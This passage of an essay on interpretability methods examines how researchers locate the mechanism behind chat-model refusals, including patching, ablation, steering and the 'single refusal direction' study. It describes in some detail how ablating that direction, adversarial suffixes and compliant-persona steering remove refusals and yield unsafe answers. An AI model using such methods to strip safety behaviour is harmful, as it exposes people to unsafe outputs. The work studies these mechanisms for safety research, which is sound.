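Each carrier is sufficient but none is necessary, so someone who ablated them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use any of them. Steering can stop the refusal where these ablations fail, if it shifts the whole sum. Subtracting 1.4 leaves 0.4, and the model no longer refuses.

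The pattern reverses if the two carriers contribute 0.3 each and the threshold stays the same. Removing either carrier lowers the sum from 0.6 to 0.3 and stops the refusal, so both are necessary. Patching only one into the soup run gives 0.3 and has no effect, so one carrier alone is not sufficient.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe these two arrangements as an OR gate and an AND gate. Noising one component at a time finds the inputs to an AND gate but misses redundant inputs to an OR gate, and denoising does the opposite. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes using both. *how to think about activation patching* similarly notes that when the combined effect of several heads saturates quickly, patching in any one of them can work well even if none is necessary.

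Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that the term usually refers to causes that aren't necessary for the effects they contribute to. Mueller argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that interpretability researchers will systematically miss such causes, because they usually test whether removing one component changes the output.

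The gap between noising and denoising is itself informative. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two effects differ by an interaction term, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Write $Y$ for the outcome, with the run in the first position and the source of the component's activation in the second:

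$$\text{interaction} = Y(\text{bomb, bomb}) - Y(\text{soup, bomb}) - Y(\text{bomb, soup}) + Y(\text{soup, soup})$$

The noising effect is the denoising effect plus this term. With 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, the example gives:

| Component | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three redundant carriers | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| One of two carriers that need each other | 1 | 0 | +1 |
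| A sole carrier | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A negative interaction therefore means that other components may be able to do the same job. But components that alone carry the judgement, the decision or the wording all fall in the last row, so this measure doesn't separate them either.

In real models, the size of the disagreement depends heavily on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each effect. The rankings correlated at 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differed by one word, but at only 0.15 on a name-completion task in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts differed more. Studies of refusal often compare harmful and harmless prompts that have little in common, so the disagreement in those studies is probably larger than on the grammar task.

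Researchers can find redundant carriers by removing some components first and then testing the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores a candidate by how much its ablation effect grows once a primary set of components is gone. In the three-carrier example, the third carrier's effect grows from 0 to 1 after researchers remove the other two. If they remove only one, the effect doesn't grow at all, so the result depends on choosing the right set to remove first. Researchers would have to test particular models to find out whether refusal has several carriers in them.

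### Patching and ablation measure different things

With the three carriers above, ablation and patching disagreed because of a threshold. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that they can disagree for a more basic reason. Suppose the carriers' contributions $\alpha_i$ simply add up, and the model refuses when the total $s$ is above zero:

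$$s(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)$$

Patching carrier $i$ from the bomb run into the soup run changes the total by the *difference* between its two values. Ablating it on the soup request changes the total by minus its *level* there:

$$\text{patching: } \alpha_i(\text{bomb}) - \alpha_i(\text{soup}), \qquad \text{ablation: } -\alpha_i(\text{soup})$$

The size of a component's patching effect doesn't limit the size of its ablation effect, or vice versa. For example, a carrier with the value 2 on both prompts has a patching effect of 0 and an ablation effect of −2. It could be a component that helps the model write any reply at all. Ablating it might then stop a refusal even though it has nothing to do with refusing.

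For the opposite case, Khemais constructs a model in which every single patch flips the decision and no single ablation does. With three carriers, the construction uses the values 1 on one prompt and −0.5 on the other, and $b$ = 0.5. Applied to the two requests, it gives:

| Experiment | Bomb request | Soup request |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.5, refuses | −1, helps |
| One carrier ablated | 2.5, refuses | −0.5, helps |
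| One carrier patched into the soup run | – | 0.5, refuses |
| All three ablated | 0.5, refuses | 0.5, refuses |

Ablating all three carriers makes the model refuse the soup request as well, rather than comply with both requests. Only these carriers distinguish the two requests, so without them the model treats both alike, and here the remaining constant favours refusal.

Khemais states the theorem for ablations that edit a model's weights, but also proves that editing a single component's weights has the same effect as changing its activation during the run. The theorem assumes that contributions add up and that removing one leaves the others unchanged. But a real attention head feeds the MLP in its own layer, so ablating the head also changes the MLP's output.

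The companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), compared patching and ablation on a circuit in a pretrained language model. Their effects differed by 0.224 to 0.852 across the five instances tested. This confirms that the effects differ but doesn't test the formula, because the theory doesn't predict the size of the gap. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found a milder disagreement in a model that makes predictions from tables. Ablating one attention head had its largest effect at layer 0, while patching had its largest at layer 6.

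### Altering one state and reading another

None of these tests separates the judgement, the decision and the wording, because they all measure the same visible refusal. One remedy is to change a state and also measure something other than refusal. In the invented model, researchers could ask two more questions about the bomb request. The model might use its judgement state to answer "Is this request harmful?" and its decision state to answer "Are you going to help?"

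| State removed | Apologises? | "Is this request harmful?" | "Are you going to help?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judgement | No | No | Yes |
| Decision | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wording | No | Yes | No |
| Vocabulary | Yes | Yes | No |

Every state now has its own pattern, apart from the vocabulary state, whose removal still does nothing.

Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score that uses the same kind of information. It divides an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of controls. If the two questions are the controls, the wording state scores 1, the decision 1/2 and the judgement 1/3. A researcher who chose the state with the highest score would again choose the wording. The decision is identified by *which* answers change, and a single score doesn't show that.

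It helps to check what a model does instead of refusing, because counting refusals alone can overstate compliance. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* sorted replies into refusals, answers that bypassed the refusal, and degenerate text. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona cut refusals of harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of the steered replies were bypasses, and 56.2% were degenerate.

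The table depends on the strong assumption that the model answers each question from the state that normally drives its behaviour. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a case where this is false. One part of the activations controlled the value a model *reported*, a different part controlled the value it *reasoned with*, and intervening on one part need not affect the other. If harm judgements worked like this, removing the state that drives refusal could leave the answer about harm intact, and a real judgement state would look like a decision.

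Researchers can also mistake a decision for a judgement. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's stated verdict on a piece of evidence can follow from a decision it has already made. If a model calls a request harmful *because* it has decided to refuse, removing the decision would also change its answer about harm. Asking about harm before the model replies should reduce this problem but may not remove it, since a decision can form before the first word of the reply.

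Another option is to measure an internal state directly. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using a head's attention or a probe's reading as the outcome instead of the text. Mueller did something similar with Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had found a feature that helps the model continue a numbered list, but their circuit had nothing leading into it because they had searched for components that affected the final output. When Mueller made the feature itself the outcome, the search found detectors for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

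Intermediate readings also matter because an outcome can depend on a step without depending on what caused that step. In a standard philosophical example that Mueller uses, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who survives by ducking but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a suspicious phrase in a prompt might trigger an extra safety check that produces a refusal, even though the model would have refused the request without the phrase. Removing the state that detects the phrase would then change the check but not the refusal.

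Internal readings also help with the vocabulary state. Removing it leaves the current refusal unchanged, but so does removing a state that records "I have refused" for use in later replies. Researchers can tell the two apart by removing the decision to refuse and then reading both states. The record disappears, so it is a downstream effect, while the vocabulary state stays active, as expected of a cue correlate.

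### Altering an earlier state and holding a later one fixed

Researchers can also work out the order of two states by changing one while holding the other fixed. The model still refuses when they remove the judgement and hold the decision on, but not when they remove the decision and hold the judgement on. The judgement therefore affects refusal only through the decision. Repeating the test with the decision and the wording shows that the decision affects refusal only through the wording.

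In a real model, an early state may have both a direct and an indirect effect. Suppose the strength of an apology is 0.8, of which 0.6 comes from the decision and 0.2 directly from the judgement. Removing the judgement normally turns the decision off too and lowers the strength by 0.8, which is the judgement's total effect. Removing the judgement while holding the decision on lowers the strength by only 0.2, which is the judgement's direct effect. For such cases, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, in which a patch affects only one chosen target instead of everything later in the model.

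*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) froze part of a model to study how refusal steering works. In an attention head, one part chooses which tokens to attend to and another determines what information to copy from them. Freezing the first part at every layer changed steering performance by only 8.83%, so most of the steering effect didn't depend on changing where the heads attend.

Patching one place at a time generally can't replace these experiments. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that when researchers patch an early head, the later head recomputes its output, and when they patch the later head, the early one keeps its original value. Single-place patching therefore never tests what happens when the early head changes and the later one stays the same, or when both change independently. Two mechanisms can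 produce the same results under all the single patches but different results in these untested cases.

Kadu and colleagues' test measures the later head's effect twice, once with the early head unchanged and once with it altered. If the results match, the later head's effect doesn't depend on the early one. They applied the test to a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that predicts which of two people a sentence should name next. In the median run, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. Because the researchers set the later head's output themselves, this result doesn't show whether the early head normally changes that output. A planned comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

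Another version of the experiment adds a steering vector at one layer and subtracts it at a later one. If the behaviour still changes, the layers in between have produced another state that carries the effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) did this with fourteen directions for word tasks in two models. Subtracting the vector cancelled the task-specific effect until late in the network, around blocks 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. Before those blocks, the models had apparently not converted the vector into anything that could produce the effect by itself.

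In the persona experiment, the researchers added the compliant persona at layer 20. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 left the refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22 brought the rate back to 42.8%. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* concludes that the persona blocks refusal after the model has computed it. But the researchers chose layer 20, and anything added there can only affect later layers. The experiment shows that a persona state *can* block refusal at a late stage, but it doesn't show that personas normally act there.

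The study's main evidence comes from projecting out the persona direction at different layers:

| Layer where researchers removed the persona direction | Refusal rate in Llama |
|---|---|
| 18 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% |
| 22 | 85.9% |
| 24 | 49.8% |

Removing the direction at layer 18 couldn't undo steering applied at a later layer, and removing it at layer 20, immediately after adding it, mostly just cancelled the steering. The later layers are more informative. By layer 24, removing the direction restored only about half of the refusals, so other states probably carried much of its effect.

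Holding states fixed can show their order, but it doesn't show what each state is. If researchers found three states in a row, each having its effect through the next, they would still need some other reason to call the middle one the decision.

### Reaching the same decision by different routes

Melloni's experiment changed the prerequisites of an experience while keeping the experience the same. An equivalent experiment for refusal would give a model different reasons to decline and different ways of expressing the refusal. This assumes that the decision state in the invented model can respond to things other than harm, such as an instruction to stay on topic.

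| Situation | Declines? | Judgement | Decision | Wording | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb request, model apologises | Yes | On | On | On | On |
| Cooking assistant declines to write a poem, with an apology | Yes | Off | On | On | Off |
| Bomb request, model changes the subject | Yes | On | On | Off | On |
| Bomb request with a jailbreak, model complies | No | On | Off | Off | On |
| Question about bombs in a museum, model answers | No | Off | Off | Off | On |

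Only the decision state matches whether the model declines in every row. The poem request separates the decision state from the judgement, and the change of subject separates it from the wording. The jailbreak is useful because it changes the decision without making the request less harmful.

This is still only a better correlation, so researchers should combine it with interventions. Removing the decision state should stop the model from declining in all of the first three situations. Removing the judgement should stop it from declining the two bomb requests, but it should still decline the poem. Removing the wording should stop the apologies without making the model help.

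The design can fail in the same way as its counterpart in consciousness research. A model may use one state to decline harmful requests and another to decline off-topic ones. A search for a state common to all refusals would then reject both, although each carries a real decision. The search could also wrongly accept any state that all the routes pass through just before the decision, or a copy of the decision in a later layer, because both would match every row.

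The final table lists what each result supports when the interventions work as intended. In practice, adding a state may also activate a dormant pathway, one that the model doesn't normally use.

| Result | Relation supported | Relation left open |
|---|---|---|
| A state differs between refused and answered prompts | Correlate | Prerequisite, substrate, downstream effect or cue correlate |
| Removing it stops the visible refusal and adding it produces one | On a causal path to the refusal | Prerequisite, substrate or downstream effect |
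| Adding it produces a refusal but removing it changes nothing | Possibly one of several redundant carriers | Whether the carriers transmit the judgement, the decision or the wording |
| Removing it stops the refusal but adding it has no effect | Needed in combination with something else | Any of the three roles, or a general component that every reply needs |
| Neither removing nor adding it has an effect | Cue correlate, or a downstream effect that the reply doesn't depend on | A state that works only in combination with others and has a backup, or an intervention that was too weak |
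| Removing it stops the refusal and changes the answer about harm | Prerequisite, such as the judgement | Substrate, if the model bases its answer about harm on its decision |
| Removing it stops the apology but the model still declines to help | Downstream effect, such as the wording | Whether it affects only apologies or other wordings too |
| Removing an earlier state has no effect while a later one stays on | The earlier state works through the later one | Which of the two, if either, is the decision |
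| Removing it stops the model from declining, whatever the reason and the wording | Substrate | A prerequisite that all the routes share, or a later copy of the decision |

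## The view that removing and restoring a behaviour identifies its mechanism

In the invented model, removing the judgement, the decision or the wording stopped the refusal, and adding any one of them produced a refusal. The view that passing both tests identifies a mechanism has considerable merit, especially compared with relying on probes, even though this example seems to count against it.

A probe can read a property from a model's activations even if the model never uses that property. Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, therefore treats probes only as clues. It requires a mechanistic explanation to predict how the behaviour will change when researchers edit the internal variables the explanation names. The vocabulary state would fail this test, although a probe could read it perfectly.

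The two interventions also make up for each other's weaknesses. When ablating a direction stops refusals, it may have damaged the model, since a model that can only write gibberish doesn't refuse either. But damage is an unlikely explanation if adding the same direction makes the model decline to discuss a harmless topic such as yoga. Adding a direction might activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, but in that case removing the direction shouldn't stop ordinary refusals. If a direction passes both tests, the model probably uses it when it refuses.

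A candidate mechanism can also fail the removal test. Before the 2024 study of refusal, Arditi and Oscar Obeso had found a set of attention heads in Llama-2 7B that could induce refusal. When they ablated these heads on a harmful prompt, or patched in the heads' outputs from a harmless one, the model still refused strongly. Arditi concluded that the heads were sufficient but not necessary, because other pathways could trigger refusal. Subtracting the heads' average "refusal signal" did stop refusals, much as subtracting from the total did in the example with three redundant carriers.

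### One direction in 13 chat models

The researchers had trouble learning much from individual components, so they looked for a direction. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post previewing their paper, proposes that many different harmful requests activate one intermediate feature, and that once it is active the model writes in a "should refuse" mode. If all refusals pass through this feature, erasing it should block refusal and injecting it should induce refusal.

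Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions in 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they derived candidate vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless training instructions, then used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose one vector.

They based the choice on how likely the model was to begin a refusal. For each model family, they listed the tokens that usually open one, such as the "I" of "I cannot" in Llama-3. With $P$ as the total probability of those tokens at the start of the reply, they computed

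$$\text{refusal metric} = \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

which is positive when $P$ is above one half. The winner was the vector whose ablation gave the lowest average on the harmful instructions, as long as it met three conditions:

- Adding it brought the average on the harmless instructions above zero.
- Ablating it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions.
- It came from the first 80% of the layers. Otherwise the procedure might have picked a direction that just stops the model from writing "I".

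The researchers tested removal by ablating the selected direction at every layer and token position while each model answered 100 harmful instructions from a separate benchmark, JailbreakBench. They checked the replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and used another model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether the content was safe. The intact models refused nearly all the requests, but ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and led the models to give unsafe answers.

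To test addition, they ran the models on 100 harmless instructions and added the vector at the layer it came from. The models began to refuse these too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The paper describes the direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

Removing the direction had little effect on the models' general abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), science (ARC) and school mathematics (GSM8K) changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Arditi and colleagues point out that this benchmark covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, topics close to those that models refuse to discuss.

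The small changes in scores on the tests of knowledge, science and mathematics make general damage an implausible explanation for the lost refusals. They don't help much in separating the decision to refuse from the recognition of harm, because those tests don't require a model to judge whether a request is harmful.

### Harm and refusal in the same contrast

Contrasting harmful with harmless instructions mixes harmfulness with refusal, and the researchers' filtering made the two overlap completely in the instructions they used to choose the vector. They dropped harmful instructions that a model was more likely to answer than refuse, and harmless ones that it was more likely to refuse. Those cases could have helped distinguish a harm direction from a refusal direction.

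Arditi himself drew this distinction when discussing an earlier study by Andy Zou and colleagues, who had also obtained directions by contrasting harmful and harmless instructions. Those directions still classified instructions with 90% accuracy after jailbreaks had made the model comply, which Arditi took as evidence that they represented harmfulness rather than refusal. So the kind of contrast his own team used can also produce a direction for harmfulness.

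The result isn't circular, even though the vector was chosen by its effect on refusal, because the test instructions didn't overlap with those used to choose it and every candidate could have failed. Arditi and colleagues see their paper as "more of an existence proof" than a study of how best to extract such a direction. But the procedure picks whichever vector has the most control over the start of the reply, regardless of what it represents. That vector could represent the recognition of harm or carry the decision to refuse. The 80% limit makes the procedure less likely to pick a direction tied to particular output words, but an earlier layer might already represent a more general plan to apologise.

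The winning vectors came from very different depths and differed a lot in strength:

| Model | Layer of the chosen vector | Refusal metric on harmful instructions, vector ablated | Refusal metric on harmless instructions, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | −14.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | −9.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | −4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | −7.8 | 0.1 |
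| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | −4.2 | 1.9 |

In Llama-3 70B, the vector only just met the condition for addition. Its score corresponds to a 53% chance that the reply opens like a refusal, compared with more than 99.9% in Llama-3 8B, so vectors with very different effects can both count as "sufficient". The vectors' depths don't show what role each one plays, since models may reach a decision at different layers and information persists in the residual stream, but the procedure doesn't ensure that all 13 vectors represent the same thing.

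"Necessary for refusal" is also broader than what the experiment tested. Ablation was tested on 100 requests, all of them harmful, so the results don't show that a model needs the direction to decline for other reasons, such as not knowing an answer.

Another problem is that the check for stock phrases measures only wording. With the direction removed, Qwen 72B wrote in one response that, as an AI language model, it couldn't provide such scripts, but then outlined the steps. The check counted this as a refusal. Because of cases like this, the researchers also had Llama Guard 2 judge the content.

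### Ablation at every layer and token position

Ablating the direction everywhere is a clean test of whether the behaviour depends on it, but this removes the direction from every stage of the computation at once. In comments on the post, Arditi wrote that the ablation matters only within a narrow range of layers. This helps locate the effect, but even a narrow range could include both the recognition of harm and the decision.

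In the paper's other experiment, Arditi and colleagues tested an adversarial suffix, a string that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request and is usually meaningless to a human reader. They found one that worked on Qwen 1.8B and ran 128 harmful instructions with it, without it, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the refusal direction was strongly active for the plain instructions, and the random suffix made little difference. The adversarial suffix reduced its activation to about the level for harmless instructions.

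This drop in activation along the direction is the paper's best evidence that the direction tracks refusal, because the requests were just as harmful with the suffix as without it. But the evidence comes from one model and one suffix, and there is another explanation. The eight attention heads that write most strongly to the direction normally attend to the harmful instruction, and the suffix shifted their attention to itself. If that kept information about the request's harmfulness from reaching the last token, activation along a direction representing harm would also have dropped.

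Another of Arditi's comments makes this explanation more plausible. The direction is highly active on the tokens of the harmful instruction with or without the suffix. Its activation there has to be the same in both cases, because a model processes those tokens before it reaches the suffix. Arditi suggests that developers could use this activation to detect the harmful parts of a prompt. Since the model can still comply when the direction is highly active on those tokens, the activation there fits recognition of harm better than a decision to refuse. At the last token, the same direction might carry the decision. Ablating the direction at every position removes both, so the models' compliance doesn't show which one refusal depends on.

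### "Mediated by" and "is"

Defenders of the paper can reply that it claims, as its title states, that a direction *mediates* refusal, and that these objections target a different claim. A mediator is an intermediate variable through which a cause has its effect, so the paper's claim is that harmful requests lead to refusals by way of this direction. That could be true whether the direction carries the judgement that a request is harmful or the decision to refuse it. The post explicitly makes no claims about what the directions represent. The paper calls "refusal direction" a functional description and says the directions could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

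This is a fair defence of the title, and the evidence for mediation is good, because harmful requests activate the direction and the models mostly stop refusing them without it. But it gives up much of the view that the two interventions identify a mechanism. The researchers acknowledge in the post that they don't fully understand how harmful text produces the direction or how the direction leads to the text of a refusal. Zhao's definition of a mechanistic explanation requires parts that fit together into a circuit, and the steps before and after the direction are missing here.

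Keeping to the weaker claim is also hard. The post's diagram of the hypothesis labels the bottleneck "should refuse", a name for the decision. The researchers describe the diagram as a simplified teaching aid, but a reader could easily mistake the label for a finding.

### The same tests in 2026

Researchers still rely on these tests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, states that the 2024 paper established that a single direction mediates refusal, and cites the effects of ablating and adding that direction. It also credits later work with separating a harm direction from a refusal direction.

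Barez and colleagues also use interventions to score necessity and sufficiency, and they note that researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient. They recommend a stricter protocol than the original pair of tests. It compares each effect with that of random components of the same size, swaps activations between inputs that represent different behaviours, and measures side effects on control behaviours.

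"Sufficient" can also mean different things. Arditi and colleagues let the later layers respond to the added direction, whereas the isolation test in Barez and colleagues' survey holds everything else at reference values. Two research teams can therefore both call a state sufficient for refusal after running different experiments.

Zhao asks for a wider set of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Even then, Zhao warns, a successful patch doesn't prove that the patched state is the only cause.

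Adding and removing a direction has become a routine check. Epifantsev and colleagues used it to verify their own refusal direction, which came from a different contrast. But different directions can have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, and steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A researcher who had found only one of the 11 could have steered with it, seen the expected refusals and wrongly concluded that it was the only refusal direction.

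## The view that an intervention finds a point of control and no more

Researchers who can make a model refuse by adding a direction have found a way to control refusal. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a "control handle" and argue that calling it the model's refusal mechanism requires further evidence. Anyone who writes that a circuit "mediates" a behaviour, or that a feature "controls" it, is making a causal claim. On this view, they should state exactly what quantity they are trying to measure, which interventions they used, and which other explanations the results leave open.

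### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The position builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three levels of causal question. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sums them up as seeing, doing and imagining. A doctor who asks what a symptom reveals about a disease is asking about an association. Someone who asks whether aspirin will cure their headache is asking about an intervention. If they take the aspirin and the headache goes, whether it would have gone anyway is a counterfactual question, because it concerns what would have happened to the same person on the same occasion.

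Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to refusal:

| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | A jailbreak worked on this prompt. What change in activations would have made the model refuse? | That change would have caused a refusal in this run |

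Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts, and 60 after researchers add a direction. Twenty prompts may have switched from compliance to refusal while the rest stayed the same, or 40 may have switched to refusal and 20 to compliance. The average effect is the same in both cases, but the effect on a particular prompt may differ. In a drug trial, nobody can directly find out which kind of change happened, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't.

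### What the evidence can single out

An estimand is the quantity that would answer the researchers' question if they could compute it exactly. It is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every other value. For example, suppose the estimand is the effect of a layer's activations on refusal, and the only evidence is a probe that predicts refusal from those activations. The effect is not identifiable, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that influences both the activations and the refusal.

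Often the evidence only narrows the explanations to an equivalence class, a set that the available tests can't tell apart. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. In the invented model with the bomb request, the judgement, the decision and the wording form an equivalence class as long as researchers only remove or add one state at a time and check for an apology. Asking the model whether the request is harmful reveals a difference, as the magnet does with the filings.

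Steering vectors have equivalence classes too, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small changes, adding a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the model's output by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each entry of the activation. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then

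$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and steering with $v + v_0$ does the same as steering with $v$. In a toy model whose later layers respond only to the first of two numbers, the vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) are interchangeable, although they point in very different directions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. For each trait they computed one vector as a difference of means and another by principal component analysis. The two were often nearly at right angles, and for sentiment in Llama their cosine was −0.54, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. Classifier scores for the steered replies differed only slightly between the two vectors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two vectors that barely changed the trait would also produce similar scores. The mathematical argument is more convincing, though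 it covers only the range in which the model responds roughly linearly.

### What patching and steering leave open

Joshi and colleagues work through several common kinds of claim. The cases of patching and steering bear most directly on refusal:

| | Patching | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers measure | Replacing some components' activations changes the average output | The output changes with the strength of the added vector |
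| What they often claim | These components are *the* mechanism | The model represents honesty, or has a refusal variable |
| What remains open | Whether the behaviour needs these components, and whether others could produce it too | Whether the vector mixes several concepts, is unique, or works by a route the model doesn't normally use |
| What would close the gap | Evidence that removing the components would have changed the output on a specific prompt, and a search that rules out other pathways | The vector works on new kinds of prompts, acts through a limited subspace, and fits a causal model of the rest of the computation |

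In symbols, a patching experiment on a set of components $S$ establishes that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde h_S), x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_x\big[p(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $do$ means that the researchers set the activations themselves and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over prompts. A claim that the model needed $S$ on a particular prompt $x_0$ is a different statement:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

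The left side is the output the model would have given on that prompt with $S$ removed.

The choice of contrast adds another ambiguity. If the honest answers in a set of prompts are also the more formal ones, researchers would be equally justified in calling the resulting feature "honesty" or "formality". Joshi and colleagues recommend repeating the test with contrasts in which the two properties vary separately. Harmfulness and refusal also vary together in the contrast that Arditi and colleagues used.

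Joshi and colleagues cite that 2024 paper as an example of purely associational evidence reported in stronger language. This is unfair, because its main results come from ablating and adding the direction. Their point about uniqueness fits the paper better. Its title refers to "a single direction", but its experiments couldn't rule out others, and researchers later found 11 refusal directions with similar steering effects.

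### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026 to find out how often claims are worded more strongly than their evidence supports. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, extracted the claims under human oversight and rated each one for both the level of evidence its method can provide and the level its wording implies. Probing counted as association, while patching, ablation and steering counted as intervention. The word "predicts" implied association, "mediates" implied intervention, and "encodes", "represents" or "*the* circuit" implied a counterfactual claim.

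By these rules, evidence from ablation supports the claim that a direction *mediates* refusal, but not the next stronger claim, that it is *necessary* for refusal.

The wording ranked above the method in 99 of the 185 claims with usable ratings, or 53.5%. In 76 cases the gap was one level, typically because researchers had patched some components and then described them as the circuit. In the other 23 it was two levels, as when researchers report a successful probe by saying the model "encodes" something. Claims in abstracts had gaps about as often as claims elsewhere (53.3% against 52.9%), so the need to be brief doesn't explain the gaps.

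However, the figure of about half is fragile. The rating scheme ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". It also counted "the circuit" as a claim that there is only one, although authors may mean only the one they found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap depended entirely on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. They also warn against citing the audit as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable, because it measures how readers *could* understand a claim.

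The ratings also varied a lot between raters. Seven language models rated the same claims with the same instructions, and the share of claims rated as having a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. One of the seven was Claude Opus 4.5 again, which this time found gaps in 41.9% of claims. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the wording, which is below the 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The original rater had been less confident in its ratings of claims with larger gaps, but agreement on confidence was only 0.11, so this pattern may be specific to one model.

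The paper also treats "encodes" inconsistently. The audit's codebook ranks "X encodes Y" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers ranks it as an association. A probing paper that uses the word would have a two-level gap under the codebook and none under the checklist. The audit is good evidence that many papers use words with no settled meaning, but much weaker evidence about how many of them overclaim.

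### Disclosing the assumptions

In May 2026, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, proposed a rule for publications. They borrow it from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect have to state the assumptions under which their data would reveal it. A paper on interpretability would have to do five things:

- State in the abstract whether it claims a cause or an association.
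- Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
- List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
- For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
- Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false.

Lin and Liu list three typical assumptions of patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the behavioural measure reflects the property of interest. Stating the third assumption is especially useful in studies of refusal. Researchers who counted apologies in the invented model would have to write down that the model apologises exactly when it has decided to refuse, and a reader could then object that a model can also decline by changing the subject.

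Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification." A high score for how well a circuit reproduces a behaviour, for instance, doesn't establish that the circuit produces that behaviour in the intact model. One coder examined ten papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, and that five used a validation score as causal support without stating such assumptions separately. Two coders checked 30 papers and found no such section either, but they saw only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had one. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (0.26, where 0 is chance agreement).

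The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu themselves raise a more serious worry, that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate. A general statement that "the metric is valid" would achieve little. Authors would find it harder to be vague if they had to name the rival explanation when stating their assumption, such as that a direction carries the wording instead of the decision.

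### A five-stage procedure and a withdrawn claim

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), published the same month, gives a procedure for the experiments themselves. Researchers first write down what they are looking for and what would count as finding it. They then extract candidate features, test them with interventions, repeat the tests under changed conditions, and measure how well the features work in their intended use, for instance as monitors.

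Munigety ran all five stages on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". For each of 16 names, a sparse autoencoder found at least one feature that was far more active when the name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one. From correlation alone, these features would seem to be the model's record of the answer.

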